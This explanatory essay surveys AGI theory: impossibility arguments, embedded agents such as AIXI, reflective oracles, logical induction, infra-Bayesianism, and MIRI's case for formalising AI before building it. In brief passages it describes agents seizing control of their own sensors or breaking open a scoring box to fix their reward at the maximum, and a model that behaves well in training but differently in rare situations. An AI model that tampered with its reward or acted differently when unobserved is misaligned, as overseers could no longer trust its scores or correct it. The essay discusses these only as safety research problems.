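Even a perfect score on these games would not show that a system can handle other kinds of task. Chollet has suggested an informal criterion, quoted by Marcus, under which AGI will have arrived when it is no longer easy to think of problems that ordinary people can solve without training and AI cannot. No single test can establish this. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, agrees with the criterion but would count only cognitive problems. It favours systems that can cope with the unexpected, because nobody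 knows the problems in advance, but two people could disagree about whether such problems are still "easy" to think of.

### Arguments that nobody can build one

Some critics argue that AGI is impossible however one defines it. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith compare it to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument, which has four main premises:

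1. AI applies mathematics to modelling the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's cognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system in this way.

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, rejects the premise that engineers must emulate the brain. He distinguishes emulating a process, which means copying how it works, from simulating it, which means only getting the same results, as when two programs sort the same list by different methods. Most AI researchers aim for simulation. They don't need to match any particular brain, because people vary widely in what they can do and an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

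He also distinguishes two meanings of "cannot" in the last premise, mathematically impossible and impossible with current mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility like that of the halting problem, where no program can determine for every program whether it will stop. But that impossibility has been proved, and they offer no proof of theirs. They show at most that current mathematics is not enough, then cite physicists such as Richard Feynman to rule out a breakthrough. Their definition of a complex system comes close to assuming what they need to prove, and a textbook they cite on the subject describes such systems as algorithmic.

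Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a mathematical argument when they say that any approximate model of a complex system will diverge from reality exponentially fast. This is a good reason to doubt that a program could predict what a particular person will say next week. But the behaviour of two people with almost identical brains would also diverge, and both would remain intelligent. Rapaport makes the broader point that models always leave something out and are useful for that reason. For example, the gas laws are more useful to a balloonist than the position of every atom.

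Landgrebe and Smith also thought it impossible to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he denied that it understood what it was saying. His reply defeats their argument that AGI is impossible, but it does not show that AGI is possible. He leaves open how much of human thinking a computer can reproduce.

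In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) argue that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They represent human behaviour as a probability distribution over situations and what people do in them. An engineer may draw examples from this distribution and use any learning method, but must find a program of limited size that behaves like a person noticeably more often than chance would. They prove that a fast method for this problem would also yield fast, randomised algorithms for all the problems in the class NP, which includes many famous scheduling and routing puzzles. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithms exist.

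Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution. The proof shows that no fast method works for every distribution, including ones built to encode hard puzzles. Human behaviour is one distribution, and the proof does not show that it is among the hard ones. Kearns and Valiant's results on cryptography have the same limitation. The argument also uses nothing specific to people, so if it were applied to images and their labels, it would imply that learning to read handwritten digits is intractable, although neural networks learn this easily.

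The distribution of human behaviour is unknown, but that doesn't make it arbitrary, and a learning method may happen to suit it. This weakens one possible defence of van Rooij and colleagues, that a method must be able to handle any distribution because nobody knows the real one. Guerzhoy points out that every real method is biased towards some solutions, and that a valid proof would have to account for these biases. It would also need a definition of "human-like" exact enough to use in a proof, which none of the proposals above supplies.

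## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, made of the same stuff and smaller than it. A robot, for example, runs its program on a processor that can overheat, lose power or wear out. AIXI receives percepts from its environment and sends actions back, but its computation takes place outside that environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player.

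AIXI also stands outside its environment for a mathematical reason. It considers every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, or at least approximate from below, but no program can compute AIXI's own actions. The environments it considers therefore do not include a world that contains an AIXI agent. According to Meulemans and colleagues, if the agent plans without a time limit, only a version that accepts any action within a fixed margin of the best is limit-computable.

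### What goes wrong

Suppose a robot has ten steps left and ten possible actions at each step. The best action earns 1. The robot can also overclock its processor, after which the best action earns 2 and the others nothing, but the heat ruins the part of the processor that chooses actions. From then on the robot picks at random, earning on average 0.2 per step and 2 in total, compared with 10 if it leaves the processor alone.

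An AIXI agent in this robot's place would expect 20 from overclocking and choose it. Its model of the environment could be perfectly accurate, since the environment does give a reward of 2 for the best action. The mistake is in the AIXI equation, which assumes that the agent will pick the best action at every later step. As Wyeth and Hutter put it, nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy.

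If the heat damaged the wires to the motors instead, AIXI could represent the problem as an environment in which its commands stop working. After watching similar robots burn out, it might also come to expect low rewards after overclocking, whatever it does next. That hypothesis is false but would lead to the right decision. The theory does not guarantee that AIXI will find such a hypothesis in time, and it cannot express what actually happens.

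A second failure occurs when two such agents meet. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show a coin. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose each believes that the other either always shows heads or always shows tails. Ann's best policy is then to copy Bob's last coin, but Bob has not considered that she might do this. If he adds that possibility, his best policy against it is to alternate between heads and tails, which Ann has not considered. If she adds that, her best policy changes again, and so on.

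In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that if each player gives some positive probability to the policy the other really follows, their predictions become accurate and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. Such beliefs are said to contain a "grain of truth". The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

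A class containing every computable policy can still leave out the opponent an agent actually faces. When two AIXI agents play each other, each considers every computable opponent, but each agent's own policy is uncomputable, so neither is among the opponents the other considers. They may still predict each other well, but the theorem that would guarantee this does not apply.

The most direct repair is to let the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts, using one universal prior over the whole sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and show that it can fail in a very simple environment, where the reward is 1 if the action is 1 and 0 if the action is 0. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain of this rule, and the total probability it gave to the rewards it has received shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI keeps that probability above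 a fixed positive number, because its prior includes a short program for the rule. In joint AIXI, a program that predicts the rewards perfectly can lose weight because it predicts the actions badly.

The problem may be limited, because the bad action sequences are uncomputable and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. A standard correction, which rescales the probabilities of the next symbol so that they add up to 1, lets joint AIXI learn every deterministic environment whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter consider the same result unlikely for environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

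### Problems without a formal statement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, built a research programme around such failures. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein listed problems that they thought had not even been stated exactly. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discussed many of the same problems in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

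One problem is how an agent can model a world larger than itself. If the world has 1,000 bits of state and the agent's memory is 100 of them, the memory has only $2^{100}$ possible states, too few to represent each of the world's $2^{1{,}000}$ states separately. The agent has to leave things out, so every hypothesis it can hold may be false in some detail. Solomonoff's guarantee, however, assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Soares and Fallenstein use the name "naturalized induction" for the problem of deciding which environments contain a given algorithm as a part, which of those should count as simple, and how to score the agent's performance.

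AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure count reward that arrives through the agent's percepts, so an agent can score well by seizing control of its sensors. Scoring the agent on the state of the world instead is difficult. Suppose the goal is to produce as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. The agent's best model of the world may be a program based on quantum physics, with nothing in it labelled "atom". The designer then has to specify how to find the diamonds in that program, and in any other program the agent may adopt as its model.

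Logical uncertainty is another gap. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a complex machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone who knows exactly how the machine is built may still not know which chute the ball will take, because working it out takes too long. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, since it gives every logical consequence of a certain fact a probability of 1. An embedded agent will face it constantly because it cannot calculate everything that follows from what it knows, especially about a world that includes its own calculation.

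Decision theory has a similar gap. To choose an action, an agent has to compare what would happen under each alternative. But a deterministic program will take only one of the alternatives, and it is unclear what "would happen" if it produced an output that it does not produce.

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and knows its own program. It looks for a proof of what each choice leads to, then makes the choice with the higher payoff. Let $S$ be the statement "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0". If the agent found a proof of $S$, it would take the $5. Both halves of $S$ would then be true, the second because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if $S$ is provable, $S$ is true, and the agent's formal system can prove this too. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if $S$ is provable, then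 $S$ is true" also proves $S$. So a proof of $S$ exists, and an agent that finds it first takes the $5.

Predictable agents also raise the question of how an agent should treat copies of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Causal decision theory compares actions while holding the other player's choice fixed, so it recommends defecting. Against an exact copy, this gives 1, although cooperating would have given 3. An agent can instead treat its own choice as evidence about the other player's. If the two choices match 98% of the time, cooperating then gives an average of 2.94 and defecting 1.08. There is no accepted rule for when this reasoning is legitimate, or for which programs count as copies when they are written in different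 languages.

Mihály Bárász and colleagues solved a special case in 2014 by letting programs read each other's code. One of their programs cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When it meets a copy of itself, it can be proved that both will cooperate if mutual cooperation is provable. Löb's theorem then implies that mutual cooperation is provable, so both cooperate. The program defects against an opponent that always defects, because no proof of cooperation exists. The method requires full access to the opponent's code and enough time to find the proof.

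Löb's theorem causes a further problem when an agent builds a successor. The agent cannot check what a smarter successor will do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor's reasoning. Suppose both agents use the same axioms and act only when they can prove an action is safe. Before approving the successor, the first agent must prove that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, if the agent can prove this for every action, it can also prove that every action is safe. A consistent agent of this kind can therefore approve only successors with weaker axioms than its own, and those successors can approve only ones with weaker axioms still.

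Soares and Fallenstein argued that safety depends on solving such problems before anyone builds a system smarter than people. The grain of truth problem and logical uncertainty now have partial solutions.

### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain type of question, even if no program could. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether any ordinary program will stop, but not whether a program that uses the oracle will. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to remove this restriction. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine $T$ output 1 with probability above $p$?", where $T$ may use the same oracle. The answer must be yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$,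 the answer may be random.

The random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a machine can ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above $p = 1/2$, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above one half, the answer would be yes, and the machine would always output 0. If it were below one half, the answer would be no, and the machine would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half, and the oracle must answer yes or no with equal probability.

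The same reasoning solves matching pennies. Suppose Ann and Bob each ask the oracle whether the other shows heads more than half the time. Ann shows heads if the answer is yes, and Bob shows heads if it is no. If Bob showed heads more than half the time, Ann would always show heads, so Bob would always show tails. If he showed heads less than half the time, Ann would always show tails, so Bob would always show heads. Both cases are contradictory, so both players must show heads exactly half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

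Reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI, uses this idea. Its hypotheses are the environments that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute. Such a machine can also compute the average over all these environments and the best action under that average, so the agent's hypotheses include environments that contain the agent itself. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed a class of policies that contains all computable policies and the best replies to beliefs about the class.

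Dogmatic priors are another problem, because an agent that predicts perfectly what happens may still be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. One solution is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. These agents come close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't know the rules at the start.

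Reflective oracles are not computable, but some are limit-computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this result from machines that output single bits to machines with any finite set of outputs. The proof builds the oracle in rounds. Round $k$ stores the probability of each answer as a multiple of $2^{-k}$, and later rounds change a correct entry by less than $2^{-k}$ in total. But some partial tables of answers cannot be completed, and the search must go back and revise them, so an observer cannot be sure that the current answers are close to the final ones.

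Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency. It is slightly easier to compute than AIXI, because one can run it for any length of time and take its current guess. However, they consider it a serious limitation that reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how the agent would treat the possibility of improving itself.

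Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring (2012) proposed the most radical version of embeddedness. Their agent is only a stretch of bits in the memory of the program that computes the world, and the world can rewrite those bits at any time. The theory can therefore represent every kind of damage to the agent, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

### Embedded universal agents

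In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, published the most detailed theory of embedded agents so far. Their agent has beliefs about whole universes, which are programs that produce both its actions and its percepts, so it learns from what it does as well as from what it sees. If it notices itself cooperating, it gives more weight to universes in which agents like it cooperate. Reflective AIXI, by contrast, has beliefs only about its environment, which may contain other agents like it but not the agent itself.

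This can make cooperation the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent gives probability $q$ to universes in which the other player is its copy, and the rest to universes in which the other player tosses a coin. With the payoffs above, it expects $3q + 1.5(1-q)$ from cooperating and $q + 3(1-q)$ from defecting, so cooperation is better whenever $q$ is above 3/7 (about 43%). Meulemans and colleagues base their agent on evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world in this way. They chose it partly because it allows such cooperation, and partly because today's AI models learn which observations tend to follow which actions, not what would happen if someone intervened.

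Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent should expect some similarity to others because copies are simple to describe. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it needs little more than 1,000 bits for both, while a universe with two unrelated policies of that length needs about 2,000. The universal prior therefore gives the copy about $2^{1{,}000}$ times the weight of any single unrelated opponent. But there are up to $2^{1{,}000}$ unrelated policies of that length, so the copy need not outweigh all of them together. Meulemans and colleagues prove only that, under the universal prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This result does not determine $q$, and an agent that overestimated its similarity to a stranger could lose by cooperating.

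The grain of truth condition requires the list of universes to include some that contain agents of this kind. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this either with reflective oracles or with their own construction, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor predicts the next bit of a universe by averaging over programs that can consult its predictions. They prove that a self-consistent inductor exists, though there may be more than one.

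| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | How likely is this machine to output 1? | How likely is this bit to come next? |
| Programs that never produce an output | The oracle can assign their missing probability to either bit | They contribute nothing to the prediction |
| Starting beliefs | Agents may have different priors | All agents share one prior |
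| Planning | No limit on how far ahead | A limited number of steps at a time |

The last row follows from a limit on how often an agent may consult the inductor before each action. The agent works around this limit by planning one step ahead and assuming that it will then act as its model of itself predicts. Once the model has learned to predict this one-step planning, adding another step amounts to planning two steps ahead, then three, and so on. An earlier proof that this process approaches full planning needed an extra condition. Meulemans and colleagues show that the universal prior violates this condition, so they let the number of planned steps grow over time.

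A robot that plans without limit would still expect 20 from overclocking its processor, because it ignores its model of itself and assumes, like AIXI, that it will choose well at every later step. A robot that plans one step ahead uses its model of itself to predict what it will do afterwards. If it has learned that robots like it act at random once overheated, it will expect 2 and leave the processor alone. Replacing the environment with a universe therefore solves the problem only if the agent also uses what the universe implies about its own future.

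In their main theorem about groups of such agents, Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium" if the grain of truth condition holds and no agent ever rules out a possible history completely. In this equilibrium, each agent does the best it can according to its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them. The guarantee is weak because, as they also prove, any deterministic policies form such an equilibrium in any environment under suitable beliefs. For example, an agent with a dogmatic prior may do nothing for ever because it expects a catastrophe if it acts. They suggest adapting active exploration methods, such as Thompson sampling, but leave this to future work.

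### Prices for unproved statements

Research on logical uncertainty studies agents that, unlike those with an oracle, can run out of time to think. By 2014, researchers had tried to define sensible starting probabilities for all the sentences of a formal language. Hutter and colleagues proposed a set of these probabilities with desirable properties in 2013, but Will Sawin and Demski proved that no program can approximate it.

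In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI made progress by treating probabilities as prices. They imagine a reasoner that runs a market in mathematical statements.

1. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, so the price serves as its probability.
2. A separate program publishes statements that it has proved, a few more each day.
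3. A trader is a program that decides how many shares to buy or sell at given prices. It must be efficient, meaning that its computing time on day $n$ grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$, and a small change in prices may change its orders only slightly.
4. To value a trader's holdings, one considers every way of assigning true and false to the statements that does not conflict with the proofs published so far.
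5. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit.
6. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its market.

Suppose the prices of a statement and its negation add up to 0.9. A trader can buy one share of each for 0.9 and be certain to get 1 back, since exactly one of the two statements is true. If the reasoner made this mistake with a new statement every day, the trader's profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore eventually avoid such mistakes, although it may make many first.

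A reasoner that meets the criterion also learns patterns before it has proofs. Suppose an efficient program lists theorems, one per day, whose proofs get longer so fast that the prover falls ever further behind. If the price of each day's theorem stayed below, say, 0.9, a trader could keep buying and gain at least 0.1 per share once the proofs arrived. The prices on the day of listing must therefore approach 1. Similarly, if no efficient trader can find a pattern in certain far-off decimal digits of $\pi$, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1.

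A logical inductor can also reason about itself. The probability it assigns to a statement that amounts to "my probability for this statement today is below one half" approaches one half, which resembles the reflective oracle's coin toss. It cannot prove that the axioms it relies on are consistent, but it gains confidence in them, as the probability it assigns to "there is no contradiction with a proof shorter than $2^n$ symbols" approaches 1 as $n$ grows. This eases the problem of trusting a successor, since high probability can partly substitute for a proof that is unavailable.

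Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It lists all efficient traders, caps each one's losses, and combines them in fixed shares into one large trader. On day $n$, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because orders change gradually with prices. If the combined trader is buying, the price can be raised until it stops, or until the price reaches 1 and buying can no longer make a profit. The combined trader's total gain over all days is therefore at most 1. If any single trader had unlimited gains, the total would eventually exceed 1, because the caps limit the others' losses.

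The algorithm finds the prices by trying possible combinations. With only 50 statements and prices in steps of 0.01, there are $101^{50}$ combinations, or about $10^{100}$, and the number of traders and statements rises every day. The theorems also concern the long run and give no useful limit on how many days the prices may stay bad. The algorithm is proof that a program can satisfy the criterion, but nobody could use it to reason about a real problem.

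A logical inductor also does not determine which action an agent should take. An agent could bet on the consequences of each of its possible actions, but bets about an action it never takes are called off, so no trader can profit from correcting the agent's beliefs about that action. Those beliefs can stay wrong, as they can for an agent with a dogmatic prior.

### Sets of probability distributions

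Another approach, infra-Bayesianism, deals with worlds that are too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe fully. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing it in 2020. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "every second bit is 0" contains all distributions in which that is true, however complicated the other bits are. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set.

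Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for taking the left aisle if it is open, 0 if it is closed, and 5 for taking the right aisle. If the robot knows only that the left aisle is open between 60% and 80% of the time, its expected reward for going left is at least 6, so it goes left. If the range is 40% to 80%, the expected reward could be as low as 4, so it goes right. An agent that assumed the middle of this range, 60%, would go left. The robot's caution is a drawback of the theory, because the worst case may be very unlikely.

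A simple version of the worst-case rule makes an agent abandon its own plans, because the worst distribution may change after an observation. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by recording, for each distribution, what the agent would have gained in the situations that did not occur. If the agent can recover from its mistakes, it will eventually do almost as well as the worst case under the best true hypothesis on its list. That hypothesis need not describe the whole world.

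In 2021 Kosoy extended the approach to embedded agents as infra-Bayesian physicalism. Its hypotheses describe the physical world and the computations that take place in it, and the agent looks for its own program among those computations instead of assuming fixed channels for percepts and actions. This addresses naturalized induction more directly than AIXI's variants do, but it is much further from anything implemented.

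Sets of distributions have since appeared in the theory of AIXI itself, in Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Their agent can maximise any continuous utility function of its history of actions and percepts, instead of a sum of rewards. Continuity means, roughly, that events in the very distant future make almost no difference. Without it, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent's utility is higher the later it first presses a button, but zero if it never does, it can always do better by pressing the button a day later.

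The extension raises the question of how to treat hypotheses that stop making predictions. Some programs that AIXI considers may produce percepts for a while and then run for ever without further output. No algorithm can exclude all such programs in advance, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, or as ignorance. In the second case, the hypothesis becomes a set of distributions, one for each way of allocating the missing probability.

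Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the agent's life before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 has a value of $1/2 + 1/4 + \dots = 1$, and always taking action 2 has a value of $2(1/4 + 1/16 + \dots) = 2/3$, so the agent chooses action 1. If rewards are never negative, interpreting the missing probability as ignorance rather than death and assuming the worst gives the same values, because the worst that can follow is a reward of zero for ever.

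If the rewards are −1 and −2 instead, the two readings disagree. If death counts as zero, always taking action 1 is worth −1 and always taking action 2 is worth −2/3, so the agent prefers action 2, which may kill it. The worst-case reading assigns the missing probability to futures in which every reward is −2. Always taking action 2 is then worth −2, so the agent chooses action 1.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists in their general setting, and that values are slightly easier to compute when a hypothesis's lack of further predictions is interpreted as ignorance. They know of no strong argument that a hypothesis tends to stop making predictions when the agent is really about to die.

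The new utility functions also leave the older problems unsolved. They depend on the agent's percepts, so they assign the same utility to a real diamond and a false sensor reading of one. This version of AIXI can represent its own death, but it still cannot represent damage like the overclocked robot's, which leaves the agent alive but changes how it chooses.

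## Whether general AI must be formalised before it is built

Much of the theory of embedded agents describes reasoners that nobody could run. Nate Soares, MIRI's director at the time, defended this kind of work in *MIRI's Approach*, an essay he wrote for a MIRI fundraiser in 2015. His argument rests on three premises:

1. If nobody could write a program for a task even on a computer with unlimited power, nobody yet understands the task.
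2. People cannot safely rely on a very powerful system that they built without understanding it.
3. They can work out the necessary mathematics in advance, before such a system exists.

Soares concluded that researchers should formalise the missing parts of the problem before anyone builds an AI smarter than people. He did not claim that engineers need a theory to build capable systems, and he noted that they were already improving neural networks by trial and error.

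### What unlimited computing power would settle

Soares uses chess as his example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had to be a hoax. Poe wrote that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move necessarily follows from another. The Turk did have a person hidden inside, but Shannon's search of the game tree later showed that a machine could play chess. Someone with Poe's understanding could not have started writing a practical chess program, however fast the computer.

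Soares thought that image recognition and conversation were past this stage by 2015. He imagines an indestructible box that presents a picture or a conversation, asks questions about it and scores the answers. Given enough computing power, a program could treat every Turing machine up to some size as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that contradict its experience, and give the answers that the rest predict will score well. The box has to be indestructible because the program pursues only the score, and would probably break the box open and fix the score at the maximum if it could. The method does not help an agent whose goal is to produce diamonds, because nobody can write a program that finds the diamonds in the agent's model of the world, even for a computer of unlimited size.

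In the comments on the MIRI essay, one reader argued that unlimited computing power can make a problem harder, because a program that looks very far ahead has to judge futures so complicated that its designers can't say which are good. Soares replied that a program need not use all the power it has. That is true, but the assumption of unlimited power may still lead researchers to ask the wrong question, as another reader argued with an example about diamonds. With unlimited power, an agent can replace all its rough models with one exact model, and its designers must then work out where the diamonds are in it. An agent with limited power would keep a rough model that includes diamonds alongside more detailed ones, and its designers would have to keep the models linked. The reader expected ordinary AI research to solve the problem of linking models, since any general system would need the solution.

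Public-key encryption is a clearer counterexample. It works only because eavesdroppers have limited computing power. With unlimited power, they could try every secret key. Soares's premise is plausible when only the program gets the extra power, but it can fail when the program's opponents get it too. This matters for embedded agents, which may have to deal with copies of themselves. AIXI, for instance, faces the grain of truth problem partly because it is uncomputable.

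Unlimited computing power can also remove the difficulty that researchers want to study. For example, an agent that could simulate its successor exactly could easily decide whether to trust it, but the open problem concerns successors too capable for the agent to simulate this way.

### Building a system and relying on it

Engineers have since built systems that hold conversations, write programs and carry out long tasks, without a theory that explains how the systems do it. The conversations fit Soares's account, because he had listed conversation among the tasks with a known solution in principle. The long tasks fit it less well. He wrote that someone who couldn't program a task for a computer the size of Jupiter probably wasn't ready to design a practical version. The premise has been a poor guide to what engineers can build, because language models often follow instructions about files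 and websites, although nobody has formalised how a goal stated in words should connect to a model of the world.

Defenders of the argument reply that being able to build a system does not mean being able to rely on it. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design had none of the capacitors a human engineer would have used. Its circuit board tracks acted as a radio receiver, and it amplified a signal from a nearby computer. It passed the test but would have failed in a room without the computer. Testing the search in a simulation would not have exposed the danger either, unless someone had thought to include radio waves.

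Tests also provide little evidence about rare failures. If a system passes 10,000 independent, randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than 3 times in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that allows almost 300 daily failures. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion with the same confidence would take about three billion tests without a failure, and the result would hold only while the system's use resembled the tests.

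One of Soares's critics proposed starting the tests early with a population of small, childlike AGIs, then keeping the safest designs and enlarging them step by step. The critic added that nobody can guarantee the safety of future generations of people either. Such testing is a reasonable way to find many faults, but developers would need some reason to think that a design will still behave well after each enlargement. That reason could come from a proof or a well-tested empirical law. This is a good argument for needing some theory, but it does not show that the theory must come from studying ideal agents.

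Simon and colleagues also give safety as a reason for wanting a theory of deep learning, since people will find it hard to regulate a technology they cannot clearly describe. They want to derive their theory from the training rule and test its predictions on real networks. The theory would come after the first capable systems but perhaps before much more dangerous ones.

### Whether intelligence has a simple theory

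There may also be no compact theory to find, which would make it impossible to do the mathematics in advance. A critic of the MIRI essay compared machine learning to computer graphics. A good graphics program combines a few simple principles with many approximations for special cases. It is too complicated to analyse as a whole, so its programmers judge it by experiment. On this view, a mind is a similar mixture of techniques, and an ideal such as AIXI describes none of them.

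Soares answered that engineers could have said the same in the 1970s about expert systems, programs that reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another. These models replaced a class of improvised methods, and Soares expects researchers to find more tools of this kind. The critic replied that graphical models had taken over only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that in most others expert systems lasted until neural networks replaced them.

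The critic has the stronger historical case, since the method that spread most widely has the less complete theory. But a messy mechanism can still meet an exact requirement. A sorting program may switch between methods depending on the length of the list, yet "sorted" has a one-line definition that anyone can use to check the result. PAC learning likewise defines success without specifying how the learner finds its rule. Even if minds are mixtures, then, researchers could formalise what a system must do, though how to write that requirement for a general agent remains unsolved.

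### Engines, aeroplanes and ciphers

Both sides appeal to history. Those who expect practice to lead point to the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water from mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot began the theory of heat engines in 1824. Engineers then learned from the theory a limit that they could not have established by tinkering. An engine that takes in heat at 450 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin cannot turn more than a third of the heat into work, whatever its design.

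Thermodynamics did not make steam engines safe, however. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, and inspections, stronger materials and pressure tests did much to reduce the danger. This seems to be only weak evidence against Soares, because those remedies depended on conditions that may not hold for AI. Inspectors could test a boiler above its working pressure, a boiler does not behave differently when tested, and people survived explosions and could build better boilers. MIRI's leaders believe the first serious failure of a superhuman AI might leave nobody to correct it.

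Aeroplanes also flew before anyone had a good theory of wings, but the Wright brothers combined trial and error with a simple formula for lift. They found that the formula's traditional coefficient was about 50% too high, and they measured some 200 model wings in a wind tunnel before their first powered flight in 1903. Much like a scaling law for language models, the formula let them plan a larger machine from small experiments without explaining why wings produce lift.

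Soares cites Turing and Alonzo Church, Shannon's work on chess, and Andrei Kolmogorov's axioms for probability as cases where theory came first. Turing's work is the best example, although Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose mechanical computer a century earlier. Kolmogorov's axioms cleared up paradoxes and made later work easier, but they support Soares less, because mathematicians had calculated with probabilities since the 1650s and insurers had used them profitably for generations before the axioms appeared in 1933.

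Modern cryptography fits Soares's argument better. In 1982, five years after the invention of RSA, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what it means for encryption to be secure. Roughly, an eavesdropper who sees the encrypted message should learn nothing about its content that she couldn't have worked out without it. Basic RSA fails this test. If the eavesdropper knows that the message is either "yes" or "no", she can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches. A secure scheme must therefore add randomness, so that the same word is encrypted differently each time.

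Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon published a stronger definition in 1991, which covers attackers who send altered messages and watch how the recipient responds. Web browsers nevertheless came to use a standard that did not meet it. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attack of this kind could decrypt a message by sending the server roughly a million altered versions and noting which ones it rejected. Definitions can also omit ways of attacking a system, as the standard ones did when they made no mention of time. In 1996 Paul Kocher recovered secret keys by measuring how long computers took to use them.

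Theory mattered more in cryptography than in steam power partly because a broken engine stops or explodes, while a broken cipher seems to work as before. Tests on ordinary messages don't reveal the flaw, because an attacker looks for exceptional ones. Many faults in AI systems are like an engine's in that they show up in use, and engineers then repair them. A model that behaved well in training but would act differently in some rare situation would be more like a broken cipher. But the analogy is imperfect, because cryptographers could say in a few lines what an attacker must not learn, and nobody has an equally short definition of what an AI must not do.

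### How MIRI's programme fared

MIRI had only three researchers when Soares wrote his essay. Agent foundations had been its main subject since 2013, but in 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to new, largely unpublished work that involved more engineering. Part of the aim was to find practical foundations for AI that people could align with their interests, without relying on gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They had also moved too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

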